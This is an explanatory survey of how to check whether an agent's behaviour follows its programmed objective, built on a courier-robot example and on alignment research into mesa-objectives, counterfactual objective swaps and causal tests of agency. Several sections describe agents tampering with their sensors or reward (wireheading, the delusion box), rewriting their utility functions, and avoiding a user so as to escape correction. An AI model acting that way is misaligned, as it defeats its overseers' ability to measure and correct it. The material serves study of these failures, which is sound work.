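# Self-auditing whether an agent's behaviour tracks its coded objective

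## What does it mean for behaviour to track a coded objective?

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, usually repeatedly and toward some goal. In many agents, the programmers write that goal down as a function that scores every outcome or a condition that counts as success. Route planners, chess programs and warehouse robots work this way to varying degrees. But coding an objective doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. A faulty map, a search that stops too early or a forgotten piece of test code can make the agent behave as though it had a different goal, and the difference may go unnoticed for a long time. Self-auditing is when an agent checks itself for such a gap, though designers and outside inspectors can run most of the same checks. The subject belongs partly to computer science, which includes the testing and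 verification of programs, and partly to epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, since a successful self-audit would give a machine a sort of self-knowledge.

### The parts of an agent

Take a courier robot that delivers parcels in a small town. Its program contains this line:

U = parcels delivered − 0.1 × energy used

An agent's *coded objective* is the utility function, goal condition or score written explicitly in its program. For example, a robot's score might add a point for each parcel and subtract a tenth of a point for each unit of energy.

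U cannot move the robot by itself. The robot also has a *world model*, an internal representation of its surroundings and of what its actions cause, which includes a street map, a list of addresses and estimates of how much charge climbing a hill uses. Its *planner* searches for actions that score well on the objective. Suppose the world model predicts that the robot will deliver 10 parcels for 10 units of energy on a long loop through town, and 8 parcels for 2 units on a short one. The planner calculates U = 9 for the long loop and 7.8 for the short one, so it sends the robot on the long loop. If the programmers had set the energy weight at 1 instead of 0.1, the scores would have been 0 and 6, and the planner would have chosen the short loop. The *policy* is the rule, explicit or implicit, that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Nobody wrote down the courier's policy, which results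 from the map, the planner, U and the motors running together.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that most optimization involves a space of options, a function that scores them, and a search for an option with a high score. The ideal is to choose the highest-scoring option, which mathematicians write as "arg max". Their survey is mostly about why a physical machine has trouble doing this. An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. It also consists of parts, which can work against each other. The courier's map leaves out nearly everything about the town, and the courier's motor controller may follow a speed rule that has nothing to do with U.

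An agent's *effective goal*, as distinct from its coded objective, is the goal that best accounts for what the agent does across actual and possible situations. A toy example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) shows why the definition includes possible situations. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" account for its behaviour equally well. The two goals would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

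### Whether the code is right, and whether the robot follows it

People often confuse the question of whether an agent's behaviour follows its code with the question of whether the code expresses what the designers wanted. Only the first is at issue here. Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction for trained systems. They use "outer alignment" for the match between the programmers' intentions and the training objective, and "inner alignment" for the match between the training objective and the objective the trained system itself optimizes for, if any. The courier is a simpler case because its objective remains in its program while it drives.

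An agent's behaviour can track its coded objective and still be the opposite of what its designers intended. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a case caused by a coding error. The researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. People compared candidate continuations, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. A KL penalty kept the text close to ordinary language. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during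 training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

This was a disaster for the designers, who called the result "maximally bad output", but training went very well as measured by the coded reward, which included the minus sign. An audit that compared the behaviour with the code would have correctly found nothing wrong.

Even without a bug, a model can follow its reward and still not do what the researchers wanted, because the reward doesn't capture it. In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and it copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by humans in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers point out that copying is very easy to check for, so labellers who checked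 mainly for that could work quickly.

The two failures can even cancel each other out. If a programmer types U with its signs reversed, and a bug makes the courier's planner look for the lowest score instead of the highest, the robot will still deliver parcels cheaply. Its owners will be pleased, even though its behaviour tracks the coded objective about as badly as possible.

### Doing well by the objective

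On what one might call the performance reading, tracking an objective means scoring well on it. Some scale is necessary, since a raw value of 9 means little by itself. One simple scale runs from what random choices would earn to what the best possible policy would earn:

tracking score = (actual value − random-policy value) / (best value − random-policy value)

Say the courier averages 9, from ten parcels on ten units of energy. A robot that picked its turns at random would average 2. The best possible policy would average 10, by using an alley that is missing from the courier's map to reach one more address. The score is then (9 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.875. To get a verdict from this one needs a *tracking threshold*, the degree of tracking at or above which the agent counts as pursuing its coded objective. If the threshold is 0.9, the courier fails. Somebody has to choose that number, and nothing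 in the robot dictates it. (Whether a robot slightly above the line could always know that it was above it, or in the philosophers' term whether tracking is a *luminous* condition, is a harder matter.)

The formula is illustrative, and its scores shouldn't be treated as precise to three decimal places. One reason is that the best value is often unknown. Twenty addresses can be visited in more than two quintillion orders, and traffic in the real town complicates the problem further. Sometimes we can at least put an upper bound on the best value. If no policy could average more than 12, the courier's score is at least 7/10, which is useful to know but doesn't settle whether it reaches 0.9.

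The score also depends on the random policy's average, which sets the bottom of the scale. A random policy that used a lot of energy and delivered almost nothing might average −10, and against that baseline the same courier scores 0.95 and passes. In some environments the score is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese, in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese. The best value and the random value are then equal, and the formula divides zero by zero. This kind of score is informative only where the agent's choices affect the objective.

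The score also depends on what "best" means. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of the same form, except that the top of the scale is the best the agent could do with the capabilities it has. The paper estimates those capabilities from subtasks, for instance by testing how accurately a model measures one block before asking it to build a tower from several. A result above 1 would mean that the agent's capabilities had been misjudged. If the courier, with its own map and planner, could manage 9.2 at most, its score on this version would be 7/7.2, or about 0.97. An owner who wants to know how much value is being lost needs the 0.875, while an engineer could learn from the 0.97 that the robot makes nearly full use of its capabilities.

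### Changing when the objective changes

On the covariation reading, behaviour tracks an objective if a different objective would have produced suitably different behaviour. This is closer to how philosophers use the word. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick applied "tracking" to the relation between a belief and the truth. As Becker and Black set out his two conditions in *The resilience of sensitivity*, the person would not believe the proposition if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief that fails the first condition, because they would have believed the same thing had it been an hour later.

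Becker and Black concede that critics have attacked the first condition as an account of knowledge on almost every ground. We can still apply it to behaviour even if Nozick was wrong about knowledge.

Nozick extended the idea to action, asking when what a person does tracks the rightness of doing it. A handout by Berker for a Harvard course on the book, *Phil. 169* (2019), reconstructs his conditions, which help clarify the vague word "suitably". In the revised version, the person would not do the act if it were not permitted, and would do it if it were mandatory. Requiring that the person would do the act if it were merely right is too strong, because when giving to either of two charities is permissible, a conscientious person might give to either one. The courier robot meets the revised standard if it would not drive the long loop when a changed objective took that loop out of the set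 of best plans, by the robot's own predictions, and would drive it when a changed objective made it the single best plan. If two loops tie, the robot can drive either.

Nozick kept the moral standard fixed and varied the facts beneath it. With a robot, one can also vary the standard, since it is a line of text. But the resulting change in behaviour has to come about through the planner. Suppose that any edit to the line for U sets off a tamper alarm that parks the robot. The robot's behaviour then depends on U in a sense, but parking doesn't show how the planner treats U. The handout deals with a similar problem about people by holding the person's motive fixed while varying the rightness of the act. The equivalent for a robot is to keep the planner running while varying U.

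In another of the handout's examples, my going to the library might track rightness. Going to the library entails going outside at some point this decade, but my going outside this decade does not track rightness, because I would have done that anyway. Similarly, the courier's choice of loop may depend finely on U, but its leaving the depot in the morning does not, because it would leave under nearly any objective someone might write for a courier. An auditor who watches it leave therefore learns almost nothing about whether its behaviour tracks U.

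An agent can satisfy either reading without the other. Suppose the designers record an experienced human courier's round and have the robot replay it, while U stays in the program but is never used. The round is excellent, averaging 9.8 and scoring 0.975, but the robot drives the same round even if the energy weight is raised from 0.1 to 1. Suppose instead that the robot has its planner back but uses a map thirty years out of date. It chooses the loop with the highest U on that map and, as it should, picks a shorter one when the energy weight rises. But it spends much of its day at dead ends. With four parcels on ten units of energy, it averages 3 and scores 0.125.

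Behaviour fully tracks a coded objective when it both serves that objective well and would change suitably if the objective were different. A firm that cared only about this week's parcels might be content with the replaying robot. It would discover the problem when energy prices rose, someone edited U, and the robot's behaviour didn't change.

### Is the effective goal really in the machine?

Everyone can agree that the courier has a coded objective, because anyone with access to the code can read it. Effective goals are more contentious. Some people think they are facts about an agent's inner workings, and others think they are patterns that observers find useful for prediction.

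The best-known version of the second view is Daniel Dennett's. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to desire, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. A passer-by who has never seen the courier robot's program can predict that it will turn left by assuming that it "wants" to deliver its parcels and "believes" that the bridge is closed. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe the stance roughly as the claim that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is goal-directed.

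*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) claims that purposeful agents do not exist in themselves and are a mental construct of observers. Its example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts the molecules of a gas. An observer who looks only at the gas will conclude that the gas wants to shrink. If the demon stops sorting on weekends, that model starts making bad predictions, and the observer has reason to drop it.

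On the other side, Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input and output. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a way to do so was carried out by its designer, not by the cap. By this standard, the replaying courier is not an optimizer either. They add that one can always invent a goal that fits a bottle cap's behaviour perfectly, namely doing whatever bottle caps do, but that such a goal is useless. This is why an effective goal is defined as the one that *best* accounts for the behaviour, rather than any goal that fits. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), a study of simple artificial creatures, similarly concludes that although the creatures look purposeful to us, apparent purpose does not establish agency, and that a system needs the right kind of internal cause-and-effect structure to have goals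 of its own.

Rajcic and Søgaard see problems with identifying a system's goal from either its behaviour or its internal mechanisms. Behaviour leaves the goal underspecified, since a mouse searching for cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or merely to stop being hungry. Looking inside does not obviously help, because different mechanisms can realize the same goal, and a mouse may succeed in searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. I would not put much weight on this result, because the networks were tiny, the tasks were synthetic, and the researchers themselves allow that the fault may lie with the classifiers. Their conceptual point is stronger. Measuring goal-directedness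 means measuring how well a particular model fits a system, and a different model might fit equally well.

The courier's case is easier than the mouse's because one of the goals being compared is already written down. But if the program counts a parcel as delivered whenever the door scanner beeps, "deliver parcels" and "make the scanner beep" will still both fit the courier's behaviour on ordinary days.

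The dispute matters less to an auditor, though, than it might seem. Whether the courier would take the short loop if the energy weight were 1 is a matter of fact, which its program, stored data and hardware determine. The observer chooses how to describe the goal and where to set the threshold. Two auditors could therefore agree on what the robot would do in every situation and still disagree about whether it pursues U, if one set the threshold at 0.85 and the other at 0.9. Both need evidence about what the robot does and would do, and they can get it in four ways. Counterfactual self-tests change the objective or the effects of actions and check whether the chosen actions change accordingly. Behavioural probes are situations built so that different candidate goals lead to visibly different actions. Verification checks the planner against the objective. Outcome monitors compare what happens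 during operation with what the objective requires or the planner predicted.

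## Why does reading its own code not tell an agent what it pursues?

Suppose the courier robot can print the contents of its own memory without error, an ability we call *exact readout*. It looks up its objective and gets the line its programmers typed, U = parcels delivered − 0.1 × energy used. (Whether such a printout amounts to knowledge is a separate question.) But many components connect that line to the wheels, and any of them can change where the robot goes without changing the line.

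### From the line of code to the street

When the robot plans, the numbers that go into U come from its world model. Suppose the engineers measured the long loop's energy use with an empty robot. When loaded, the robot uses 30 units there instead of 10, so the loop is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is less than the 7.8 of the short loop. The robot takes the long loop anyway, because its model still assumes 10 units and gives a score of 9. The energy weight in the code is 0.1, but an observer who knew the true energy figures and tried to infer the robot's objective from its choices would conclude that the weight was below about 0.071, since the short loop wins at any higher weight.

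The planner can go wrong even with a perfect model. It cannot score every route, so programmers give it a time limit. Suppose it considers routes with the fewest stops first and returns the best one it has found after half a second. On busy days it never gets past eight stops, so the robot delivers eight parcels and brings the rest home. A shopkeeper on the route might reasonably guess that it has a quota. Delegating part of the work can also cause problems. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a house-building agent should not start up a sub-agent whose only goal is building stairs. A courier that hands battery management to a separate routine could likewise spend hours charging instead of delivering.

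Finally, the robot has to carry out the plan. Suppose a collision-avoidance routine can override any steering command, and it mistakes open garden gates for obstacles. Although U, the map and the planner are all correct, the robot will plan a delivery to each house with an open gate, roll past it, and come back with the parcel.

A readout of U is identical in all three cases and in a robot with no faults. Reading the rest of memory helps somewhat. The robot would find the half-second limit, for instance, but it would not find out that the energy figure was wrong, because the hill itself is not in its memory. Rice's theorem also rules out any general procedure for deciding, from the text of an arbitrary program, how that program will behave.

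### The delusion box

The robot also can't directly observe how many parcels are behind people's doors. It has only sensor readings, and it can interfere with its sensors.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied what a very capable agent would do in this position. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. At each step, the box runs a small program written by the agent on the environment's observation, then gives the agent the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It represents any way an agent might tamper with its inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

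Take an agent whose utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. With the box, it can set that reward to 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The first quantity exceeds the second once

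p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that could honestly earn 0.8 per step will therefore switch to the box by the time it is about 83% confident that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will also use the box. An agent whose goal is a condition on its observations can feed itself the shortest sequence that meets the condition. An agent that scores points for predicting its next input can make its inputs very predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since output it wrote itself teaches it nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and the result for the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its true environment.

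The courier's delusion box is its door scanner. The robot could stay at the depot, wave one parcel in front of the scanner all day, and log 500 deliveries for almost no energy. Whether that departs from U depends on how the program defines "parcels delivered". If the quantity is the number of beeps, the robot is tracking its coded objective very well, and the fault lies with the programmers. If it is a fact about where the parcels are, the robot has stopped tracking the objective. The printed line is the same in both cases, and the words "parcels delivered" don't settle the question, because programmers choose variable names for their own convenience and could have called this one x.

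This sort of tampering is usually called *wireheading*, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the task poorly, so a better specification would help. A wireheading agent interferes with the measurement itself, so the system must be designed to keep the agent from controlling its reward signal.

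### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent can avoid the delusion box if it scores its model of the world instead of its observations. He took the idea from his own experience. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he evaluated this mental model.

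His proposal has two steps. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. The program has internal states, which can stand for parts of the world that the agent does not see. The agent then averages utility over the possible histories z of those internal states, weighted by how probable each one is:

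u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over z

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains something like a switch, which holds its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch. By observing the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its own observations with any values, but its model predicts that it would then be unable to see the switch and would average 0.5, so it doesn't overwrite them. A courier built like this would score a plan by the number of parcels it predicts will end up behind customers' doors, so scanning a parcel without delivering it would score nothing.

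Hibbard acknowledges gaps in the proposal. He has two small examples and no proof for any broad class of agents. The agent's incentive to keep observing comes from uncertainty, so in a deterministic world it would gain nothing from further observation once it had learned an accurate model. The agent also needs a good model. In the note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he writes that if he modelled a pistol as a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that even a model without serious errors is learned from limited experience with limited computing power, so a utility function computed from it only approximates the one the designers intended.

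The most awkward gap for a self-audit is between the words of the objective and the agent's model. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they write specifications, such as "parcel" and "customer's door", and leave the agent to find matching structures later. A specification may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard also allows that the matches may change as the agent keeps learning. The courier might at first match "delivered" to parcels inside a house and later match it to parcels within two metres of one, although the text of the specification has not changed. In the extreme case, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss as an *ontological crisis*, the things an agent values do not appear in its improved model at all.

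Theorists are still working on utility functions for agents like AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a general class that, by its own account, includes Hibbard's and several others. If an objective refers to parcels, somebody still has to specify what counts as a parcel.

### Would the robot rewrite the line?

An agent that can modify its own program could also change U. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would avoid doing so, because its goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions pursue it too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future.

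Suppose the courier finds a maintenance port that lets it replace U with the constant 1,000. If it did, every plan would score the same, and it would stay in the depot. It could instead leave U alone and drive the long loop, for a score of 9.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. Rewriting gets 1,000 and the loop gets 9, so it rewrites. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that gives everything full marks.
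- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if self-modification had no effect on them. It expects to drive the long loop whether or not it rewrites U, so both options get 9 and it may do either. The danger here is accidental damage. The paper counts a Mars rover that runs into a rock and harms its own computer as a case of self-modification.
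- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts that its later actions will follow from whatever program it then has. Rewriting leads to days in the depot, which the present U scores at 0. It keeps U.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, any policy it later adopts will do just as well by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its planner.

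The theorem requires that the agent optimize perfectly and know which of its actions would modify it. Its utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe must not depend on the modifications themselves. According to the paper, the result also does not cover tampering with inputs, so a realistic courier would preserve U but might still tamper with its scanner's input by waving a parcel at it.

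Designers do not always want an agent to keep its utility function, either. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent in a small grid world is supposed to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. Its oversight is useful here, although much the same oversight makes the ignorant agent unsafe. The paper also shows that the argument for preservation can easily fail. For example, if other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them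 that it will cooperate.

### Why the guarantee needs a perfect planner

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that a nearly perfect agent is not necessarily nearly safe. The agent's choices are always within a small amount ε of the best available, measured in total expected value. Future value is discounted by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.9 a point at the next step counts for 0.9 of a point now.

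Suppose the agent adopts a modification that will cost it an amount L at step t. Seen from the first step, that loss counts for only γ^(t−1) × L. The agent may accept it as long as the discounted figure is no more than ε, so L can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1), a quantity that grows exponentially with t. If utility per step lies between 0 and 1, the total at stake is never more than 1 / (1 − γ), and the worst-case loss is

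min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 10. The worst-case loss is about 1 by step 23 and reaches the full 10 by step 45. For example, the courier robot might install a planner that works well all winter but drives in circles from April. In December, April's rewards are discounted so heavily that the flaw falls within the margin of error.

Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. Only errors in choosing compound through self-modification. A perfect optimizer whose utility function, beliefs or discount rate are slightly wrong also loses value, but the possibility of self-modification does not make the loss grow over time, because the agent never adopts a change that looks worse to it.

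These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this way. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself at will and that no human can step in to correct it, which does not describe a delivery robot with locked firmware. But any planner that stops its search early is an approximate optimizer, so the 2016 theorem gives it no guarantee. Tětek and colleagues also point out that knowing the size of its own ε would not necessarily help the agent, since its reasoning about that number would be subject to the same error.

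An agent's performance can also drift without any change to its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reports such a result, in which an agent's true score falls because the proxy it uses for its objective differs from the objective itself.

### Objectives that stay behind in training

The courier at least uses U whenever it plans. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes agents like this, which simulate the probable outcomes of different policies and score them with their current reward function. It notes that these agents are easiest to build when they know the reward function's parameters.

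Many learning systems work differently. Imagine a second courier that runs on a neural network. Its makers put the network through millions of simulated rounds, computed U after each one, and adjusted the network's numerical weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Then they copied the finished network onto the robot and left the training script on a server in the office. If this robot reads its own memory, it finds several million network weights but not U. If someone changes U's energy weight on the server from 0.1 to 1, the robot drives exactly as before until its makers retrain it.

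The standard source for this distinction is a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They call the training objective the *base objective*, and the objective that the trained system itself optimizes for, if it has one, the *mesa-objective*. They point out that once training ends, the system's output no longer depends on the base objective. Because training selected the system for scoring well, it will usually keep scoring well in situations like those it trained on, but it may not in unfamiliar ones, as experiments with trained agents have confirmed. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

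Strictly speaking, the second courier has no coded objective. It may have an unlabelled mesa-objective somewhere in its weights, or only a large collection of habits that no single objective organizes. Other designs are mixed. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, which searches a tree of possible futures whenever it evaluates an action. Its programmers wrote the search, but the agent learns the representation of the world that it searches through. A printout of such an agent's memory would reveal its search procedure more readily than its objective.

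An engineer might leave a copy of U on the second robot so that it can log its score each evening. The robot would then carry an objective that doesn't affect its driving, like the robot that replays a recorded round. An exact readout would show the same line in both couriers, so to tell them apart, someone would have to change the line and see which robot takes a different route.

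## What can an agent learn by testing itself with a different objective?

The most direct way to find out whether a coded objective affects an agent's behaviour is to edit the objective and see what happens. The courier robot, or an engineer, can do this in five steps:

1. Copy the robot's software, including its map, planner and stored data.
2. In the copy, replace the objective with one under which a different action is best.
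3. Leave everything else alone.
4. Run the copy on the same parcels.
5. Check whether the action it chooses serves the new objective.

Suppose the robot can take one of two routes. Route A delivers 10 parcels for 20 units of energy, and route B delivers 8 for 5. Under U, with its energy weight of 0.1, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the robot should take A. For a copy with a weight of 1, A scores 10 − 20 = −10 and B scores 8 − 5 = 3, so the copy should take B. A robot that always takes A, perhaps because someone left a test route in its code, would pass the test under U but fail it when the weight is changed to 1.

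The size of the swap matters. The two routes tie at a weight of about 0.133, so raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.13 should change nothing, and a robot that stays on route A has not shown much. Raising it to 0.2 gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 7. Here is what four different robots would do:

| Robot | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its planner works | A | B | B |
| It always takes A | A | A | A |
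| It takes B only if the weight is above 0.5 | A | A | B |
| Its planner picks the lowest score | B | A | A |

The robot with the 0.5 rule passes the large swap and fails only the smaller one, so testers need several swaps, including some just past the point where the best action changes.

### Changing in the wrong direction

The robot that picks the lowest-scoring route responds to every change in U that matters, but it always takes the worse route. In the last step, the agent therefore checks whether its new action serves the new objective, because a change in action alone doesn't show that it does.

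Some formal measures don't distinguish pursuing an objective from avoiding it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a policy by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that heads towards its cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. But a mouse that heads *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random, which an audit of tracking needs to do.

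In a July 2026 experiment, reported in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026), a language model behaved a little like the lowest-score robot. Li wrote 25 fictional consumer decisions, such as a choice between a language course with more live sessions and one with more practice drills. The user always said the two features mattered equally. Li gave the model a private objective to get the user to choose a particular option, dishonestly if necessary, and ran each decision with the objective favouring one option and then the other. This amounts to an objective swap, although the objective was in a prompt and not in code.

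A reply scored +1 for recommending the favoured option, −1 for recommending the other, and 0 for making no choice. A model that always recommended the same course would therefore average zero across the two targets. Li compared two arrangements, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the direct arrangement, a single call to the model received the objective and answered the user. In the mediated arrangement, earlier calls reworded the objective, and the call that answered the user received the new version but not the original. The test covered 25 decisions, with two targets, two arrangements and five repetitions, for a total of 500 replies.

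| Arrangement | Chose the target | Chose the other option | No choice | Average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% | −0.156 (−0.228 to −0.088) |
| Mediated | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% | 0.196 (0.120 to 0.272) |

The gap between the two averages was 0.352, with a 95% interval of 0.256 to 0.448, and it was positive for 22 of the 25 decisions. In the direct arrangement, the advice depended on the objective but on average went against it. Li suggests that the model may have recognised or distrusted the manipulative motive, but notes that the experiment measured recommendations, not reasons. Most people would be glad of this result, but it means the system's behaviour failed to track its objective.

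The experiment also gives a reason to test whole systems, because anyone who had tested the model only in the direct arrangement would have predicted the wrong sign for the mediated one. So the courier's engineers should run the swap on the whole robot, including its collision-avoidance routine, as well as on the planner. However, the study covers only one model and a set of invented decisions, the arrangements differ in their prompts and number of calls, and Li could not establish that whoever classified the replies did not know the target.

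### Changing what actions cause

An auditor can also leave the objective alone and change the effects of the agent's actions, which doesn't require finding the objective first. The idea comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). *Discovering Agents* defines agents, roughly, as systems that would switch to a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

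In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right.

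Kenton and colleagues draw this as a graph in which arrows stand for causes, with one arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Each of these three items also has a *mechanism* node for the rule behind it: how the mouse decides, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese tends to be. If the mouse is an agent, arrows run from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese to the mechanism for its decisions. To find these arrows, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse decides differently. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left should make the mouse choose left instead of right. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way should have the same effect. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should choose right again.

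In the courier's case, an engineer might add a hill to the copy's map so that route A uses 40 units of energy. A then scores 10 − 4 = 6 under the original U, and the copy should switch to B, which still scores 7.5. The copy must know about the hill, because if the engineer changes only the simulated street, the copy will keep taking A. That would show that its map is outdated, but not what the robot pursues. Kenton and colleagues include this requirement in their method, and suggest that an agent could learn of a change through repeated trials.

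Their method can also separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Once its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. Suppose we want to know whether the courier saves energy because U penalizes using it, or only because a flat battery would end its round. We can give the copy an unlimited battery and then add the hill. A robot that follows U will still switch to B, while one that only wants to finish its round will stay on A.

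A further check detects reflexes by making both route choices lead to the same road. A working planner with a fixed rule for breaking ties will then make the same choice however steep the hill is, because the choice no longer affects the result. A robot hard-wired to take route B when the hill is steep will still switch routes as the steepness changes, which shows that it was never switching to get a better result.

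The courier that runs on a neural network, with no U on board, is a harder case to test. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy will in general fail their test by itself, because it is frozen and can't adapt when its actions have new effects. They say the same of a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, and retraining would have produced a different network, so each passes if we include the process that created it. Including that process makes sense if one wants to understand where the goal-directedness came from. It doesn't much help a firm whose robot is already on the street with a frozen network, because the robot passed the test only in combination with its training.

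The test can find dependences that nobody intended. One example in the paper is a recommender system that maximizes *predicted* clicks, according to a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Earlier researchers had proposed this design to remove the system's incentive to shift users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that if engineers build the model from past click data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, which will change the recommendations. The diagram for the original proposal didn't show this path.

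Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right graph, but only under strong assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. A planner that stops searching after half a second will not do this. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of the courier robot includes scanner beeps but not where the parcels end up, the procedure may label the beeps as what the robot values.

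In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton's (2022) forum summary of the paper of the same name, Ryan Carey objected that physical systems don't come divided into policies and mechanisms. He doubted that questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the method relies on a division of variables but said that a natural one emerges when the same situation recurs many times. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes or a no, whereas tracking comes in degrees. Carey's objection has less force for the courier, because its programmers have already put the objective, the map and the planner in different files.

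### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing the test shows that the robot's objective, or its predictions about its actions, affected its choice in the right way in the cases tested, so the robot isn't replaying a recorded round. A robot can pass and still perform badly, as the courier with the outdated map would. The test also doesn't establish whether "parcels delivered" refers to parcels or to beeps.

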